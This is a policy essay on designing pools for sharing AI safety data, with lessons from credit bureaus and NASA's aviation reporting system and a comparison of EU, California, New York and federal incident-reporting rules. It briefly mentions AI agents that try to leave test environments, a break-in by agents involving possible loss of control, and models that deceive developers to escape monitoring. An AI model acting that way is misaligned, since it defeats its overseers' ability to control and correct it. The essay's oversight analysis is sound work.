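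Lawmakers already scale some duties to a developer's size. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million to share the cost of the office that will enforce it. Their shares are "pro rata", but the clause doesn't specify whether they are proportional to revenue or to something else.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has two size thresholds. A "large" developer has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one has had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Outside checks become stricter at each threshold. A start-up that spends $20 million adapting an open-weight model would be far below both.

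### Who should hold the data?

The firm or agency that holds the data can undermine rules that are fair on paper. In the 1990s, Mexico's bank association formed a credit bureau with two credit-reporting companies. Two other firms tried to set up competing bureaus but couldn't get the banks' records, and one went out of business. Jappelli and Pagano say the banks' exclusive deal with their own bureau also kept new lenders out, because those lenders had no comparable source of information. Mexico's central bank made private bureaus sell one another their records of defaults, but that was not enough to promote competition.

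A neutral holder of the pooled data has no stake in any member's success, so it gains nothing by refusing an entrant. It can also encourage contributions, because a leading lab that wouldn't send a sensitive finding to every rival may still give it to an independent laboratory that will pass it only to affected labs.

Jappelli and Pagano found that most countries had only a few large credit bureaus, and some had just one, because a bureau with more records is more useful. A pool of safety data would probably also tend towards a single holder, so members might have no alternative if that holder treated them badly. An entrant therefore needs a right to appeal, and the holder needs funding that doesn't depend on pleasing the largest labs.

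People listed in credit records need protection too. If a bureau wrongly lists someone as a bad risk, the lender usually refuses the loan and never discovers the error. Jappelli and Pagano say bureaus therefore prefer wrongly negative reports to wrongly positive ones, and that letting people inspect and correct their own files improves accuracy. A pool that lists suspected distillers could give start-ups the same right to inspect and correct their entries.

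### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

Aviation has the best-documented system for sharing reports of near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no channel for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

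The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over the reports and began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with their name and contact details on a separate strip. Expert analysts read the account and may phone the sender with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. The analysts remove the names of people and companies from the account, and delete or generalize dates and other details that could identify them. They add selected accounts to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards to people who can fix them.

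Under FAA policy, a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can avoid a fine or licence suspension by using the receipt to show that they sent NASA a report within 10 days. The FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots who have had another violation in the previous five years. A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the reports themselves for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

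NASA's reporting system avoids the conflict over reciprocity. People who report incidents receive legal protection rather than access to data, so NASA can let everyone search the database, including a new airline that has not yet flown.

A similar reward could change what AI labs report. In the earlier example, a lab was better off hiding an incident if the chance of discovery was below 20%. If legal protection cut the cost of disclosure from $10 million to $2 million, that threshold would fall to 4%.

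Most of this protection would have to come from governments, because a private pool can't stop a state from suing its members. Governments would also have to decide which events the protection covers. Under a rule like aviation's, a lab could get protection for reporting an agent that tried to leave a test environment, but probably not for a break-in that harmed another company. The protection would be most useful for near misses, which a lab can easily hide.

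Anonymity would protect AI labs less than it protects pilots, because so few companies make frontier models. Taking reports from individual employees would help hide the sender, but readers might still recognise the company.

If a pool can't hide a lab's name, it could at least remove the name after a while. Belgium's public register of consumer debts deletes a late payment one year after the borrower catches up and a default after two years, and it keeps nothing for more than 10 years. According to Jappelli and Pagano, borrowers who have missed payments have little reason to catch up if the record is permanent. A pool could similarly drop a lab's name after the lab repairs a flaw but keep the technical description, which an entrant might need years later.

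### What aviation's data can and cannot show

NASA has received over two million aviation safety reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year recently. This shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers to an organisation they trust. The reports also set a minimum for how often something happens. If 1,000 reports describe separate cases of pilots entering the wrong runway, it happened at least 1,000 times.

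Incident reports can't show how common an error is, or whether it is becoming more common. Suppose pilots enter the wrong runway 10,000 times in one year and report 10% of the cases. The next year they do it 8,000 times and report 20%. The number of reports rises from 1,000 to 1,600, even though the error has become less common. Rule violations may also be overrepresented, because the offer of legal protection gives people an extra reason to report them.

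Airlines avoid part of this problem by collecting data automatically. Aircraft recorders log speed, altitude and many other measurements throughout each flight, and software finds events such as an overly fast approach. Since 2007 airlines have pooled these data, along with reports from their crews, in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. The nonprofit MITRE holds the data and removes identifying details. An airline can compare its own record with the industry's, but can't look up a named rival's.

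Flight recorders cover ordinary flights as well as bad ones, so analysts can calculate how often problems occur. Suppose a new airline has three dangerous approaches in 10,000 flights. The airline can't tell from its own data whether that is unusual. If the industry average is one in 10,000, it has a reason to investigate, although three cases could still be bad luck. For AI labs, automatic logs of their agents' activity could supply the usage figures needed to calculate pooled failure rates.

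Pooled data help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found 85 cases there between October 2021 and December 2024 in which a helicopter and an airliner came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration had the data but hadn't removed the danger. A safety pool therefore needs someone responsible for spotting patterns and warning the labs concerned.

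Aviation is good evidence on how to obtain reports, but much weaker evidence on how sharing affects market entry. Mergers, airport access and fuel prices have influenced airline concentration, so changes in it don't show the effect of sharing. Airlines also have a stronger common interest in safety than labs do, because a crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, while a safer lab may win customers from a less safe one.

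### Who loses most from expulsion?

Private credit bureaus punish lenders that supply late or inaccurate data, with penalties that range from fines to loss of membership, according to Jappelli and Pagano. In an AI pool, the threat of expulsion would be weakest against the leader, which in the example would lose access to only $10 million worth of findings, compared with $70 million for the entrant.

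If hiding one finding saves the leading lab $5 million and an audit has a 20% chance of discovering it, the penalty must exceed $25 million for its expected cost to outweigh the saving. Losing access to findings worth $10 million would not be enough, but expulsion for three years might be. A fine based on revenue could deter the leading lab without bankrupting an entrant.

An auditor could compare a lab's internal logs with its reports and ask why the lab left something out. This would catch some deliberate withholding but miss incidents that left no record. The proposed FRONTIER Act has useful rules for keeping auditors independent. It would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, forbid either from having a financial interest in the other, and forbid fees that depend on the audit's result.

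Those audits would check whether a developer followed its own published safety framework, so a lab with a weak framework could still pass. But the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. An entrant could learn from these how larger labs organise their safety work, even without the technical details.

Members can also use audits to remove a competitor. A pool should publish its grounds for expulsion and let someone other than its members decide each case, which would also reduce the antitrust risk.

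### Keeping dangerous details back

Security researchers often give a software company time to repair a flaw before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero, which looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. A similar delay could make labs more willing to share jailbreaks, but it could leave entrants exposed to them in the meantime.

A pool should delay publishing a flaw to the general public, but it should tell small labs with the same flaw without delay. Suppose the members of a closed pool learn of a jailbreak on day 1 and need 30 days to repair their models, and the pool publishes it on day 90. An entrant that has the same flaw and also needs 30 days stays exposed until about day 120, and attackers may move to it once the leaders' models are safe. A fixed deadline for publication also prevents a contributor from citing "security" to keep information secret indefinitely, though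 the pool will need an exception for material such as instructions for making a pathogen.

A neutral holder could reduce the risk further by turning the leaders' findings into a held-out test and running it on the entrant's model. Suppose the leaders have found 70 types of failure that the entrant doesn't know about, and the entrant's model shows 45 of them. The holder gives the entrant details of those 45 and keeps the other 25 secret, so fewer dangerous prompts circulate. The entrant's engineers also don't have to check findings that don't affect their model.

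The holder could also keep some examples of each of the 45 flaws private and use them to check the repairs, much as AILuminate uses its hidden prompts.

Third-party tests also make it harder for labs to withhold flaws. A tester that regularly attacks every member's models will find some flaws that their developers have not reported. It can also check whether submitted jailbreaks work and reject those that do not. How well this works depends on the tester's skill and on which dangers it chooses to test for.

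### Private bureaus and public registers

All these rules fail if the leaders choose not to join. Many governments have dealt with the same problem in lending by requiring banks to report to a public credit register. Of 46 central banks that answered Jappelli and Pagano's survey in the late 1990s, 19 ran one.

| | Private credit bureau | Public credit register |
|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Lenders that choose to join | All lenders the law covers |
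| What it collects | Often details of individual loans, combined with other records | Mostly each borrower's total debts, above a minimum size |
| Who reads it | Usually contributors | Usually the lenders that report, and central bank staff |
| Main weakness | Lenders with the most to lose can stay out | Small loans and useful details may be missing |

Public credit registers and private credit bureaus had similar effects on lending, and governments were more likely to create a register where no private bureau existed. Jappelli and Pagano say a register can also serve as antitrust policy, because banks may refuse to share information when sharing would increase competition most.

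But they also warn that compulsory sharing can discourage research, as it did in Gordon and colleagues' model. Paying those who supply findings would help. So would requiring labs to report incidents while keeping the sharing of red-team findings voluntary, since few labs would deliberately cause incidents in order to report them.

A register's usefulness also depends on its reporting threshold. In 1998 Germany's credit register covered only borrowers with loans of about $1.7 million or more, while Brazil's had no minimum. Where the threshold was high, private bureaus still had a large market. A private pool of AI near misses could similarly exist alongside a public register of serious incidents.

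National registers can also leave out activity abroad. Italy's Ferruzzi group had built up almost $20 billion of debt by 1993, partly through foreign subsidiaries whose loans the Italian register did not normally record. An American or European register of AI incidents could similarly omit those at foreign labs, including labs whose open-weight models domestic start-ups use.

Most credit registers share the combined data with the lenders that report to them. But Israel and Greece kept databases of large loans that only the central bank could use. Those databases may have helped officials supervise banks, but they could not help a new bank judge a borrower. The AI incident laws mostly restrict access in a similar way.

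### What the law makes labs report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belong to this group. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission can fine providers from August 2026.

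The Act requires reports "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which labs can use to show that they comply, gives more exact deadlines:

- *Two days* for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- *Five days* for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights.
- *Ten days* for a death.
- *Fifteen days* for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

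Labs that follow the Code also update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. A lab that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's duties. Neither document requires labs to send incident reports to one another.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Federal legislators introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in committee. As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

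| Law | Who must report | Normal deadline | Status in December 2026 | What other labs may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under the Code) | In force | No automatic access to reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that used over 10²⁶ operations | 15 days after discovery | In force | An anonymous yearly summary from January 2027 |
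| New York's RAISE Act | Same computing threshold | 72 hours after learning enough to believe an incident occurred | Signed, but not yet in effect | An anonymous yearly summary from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Same computing threshold | 72 hours after learning enough to believe an incident occurred | A bill | An anonymous yearly summary from 2028, and redacted audits of larger developers |

All three American texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also require smaller developers to report critical incidents if their models meet the computing threshold. But New York's fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large developers. A start-up that makes small changes to someone else's open-weight model would probably fall outside the RAISE Act, which counts the computing power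 the developer itself uses or intends to use.

New York defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and its definition closely follows California's. Stolen weights or loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only other incidents that count are those where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

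The Hugging Face break-in caused no reported injuries, and nothing suggests $1 billion of damage. It would probably count under these state laws only if the agents' behaviour met the test for deception. The FRONTIER Act would cover loss of control even without an injury, so the break-in would be much more likely to qualify. Under Europe's Code, it would probably be a serious cybersecurity breach, although the EU AI Act regulates models on the European market and so may not cover one of the models involved, which was unreleased.

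California's attorney general called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times. If few of the 80 meet the state's definition of a reportable incident, its official reports will omit most of what labs could learn from one another.

Even a report of a qualifying incident may contain little that an engineer can use. Under the reporting section of California's SB 53, the report form covers the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the event involved internal use. The state can send the report to legislators, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The section does not list competing labs as recipients, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests.

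California's first yearly incident summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). CalMatters (2025) noted that readers won't learn which models were involved because the summaries will be anonymous. If the state reviewed only two incidents, even a careful description might reveal the labs, so officials may publish very little. An incident in February 2027 might not appear in a summary until January 2028, a delay almost four times as long as the best open-weight models' current lag behind the frontier.

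A report that only a regulator reads does not help an entrant repair its model, though it could help indirectly if the regulator used it to issue a warning or improve a safety rule. New York's yearly summary may include anything its AI office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could include technical lessons. A legislature could go further by requiring regulators to remove identifying details and send useful findings to all developers within, say, 30 days.

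Compulsory reporting also offers less protection than aviation's system. In New York, the office must consider sending incident reports to the state attorney general, who can sue developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive reports directly. Keeping reports from the public protects a lab's reputation but doesn't guarantee leniency. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation, so a testing company that reports a danger posed by a client could lose business.

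The two kinds of sharing can also interfere with each other. If a lab reads about a flaw in a voluntary pool, checks its logs and finds that the same flaw caused a serious incident, New York's rule would give it 72 hours to report. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a pool exposes them to reporting duties, and that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports. Its members benefit from lighter duties, but the concern about reduced sharing fits the evidence from aviation, where pilots got a separate channel for admitting mistakes. The concern about unreliable reports is weaker, since both state laws let developers amend their first reports.

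### Three complete designs

Each rule's effect depends on the others, so it helps to compare whole systems. In a closed club, the leaders run the pool themselves and share with one another under a strict reciprocity rule. In a tiered pool, a neutral holder admits labs of any size, charges them by size, tests their models and gives each lab the details relevant to its own flaws. Everyone else gets delayed, anonymous summaries. Members face audits and fines, while a law protects honest reports of near misses. Under a compulsory public register, every developer above a threshold reports incidents to a regulator, which removes identifying details and shares the findings with all those developers.

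The choice of rules could greatly affect how many flaws the entrant fixes. In a closed club, it gets none of the leader's findings. In the tiered pool, it learns of the 45 flaws that affect its model and, at its earlier repair rate of 40%, fixes 18 of them. If serious incidents had exposed only 10 of those flaws, a register of such incidents would lead to four repairs at the same rate. Including near misses would lead to more repairs, but those are the hardest events for a regulator to check.

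The tiered pool is the most useful to entrants in this example, but it needs money, a change in the law and the leaders' cooperation. A register can work without the leaders' consent. A country could also use a register for serious incidents and a protected pool for near misses and red-team findings. No current law in the comparison fully creates either one, because none returns detailed incident reports to other labs.

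| | Closed club of leaders | Tiered pool with a neutral holder | Compulsory public register |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free-riding** | Low if members can judge one another's contributions, but worthless reports may still satisfy the rule | Moderate: fees reward suppliers, and tests filter out worthless reports | Low for incidents, but labs may do less research if they must share its results |
| **Withholding** | High for embarrassing findings, because rivals read them and members have no legal protection | Lowest for near misses if legal protection is credible, though leaders can still refuse to join | Lower for incidents with victims, but high for events that only the lab can see |
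| **Security** | Strong against leaks because few people have access, but outsiders stay exposed to known flaws | Good if the holder is secure, because each lab sees only what it needs, though one break-in could expose everything | Weakest if detailed reports reach every developer, and safer but less useful if the regulator removes the details |
| **Entry** | Worst: entrants pay to rediscover what members already know | Best: entrants can join with few findings and pay according to size | Helpful if findings return to entrants quickly, and of little direct use if only officials read them |
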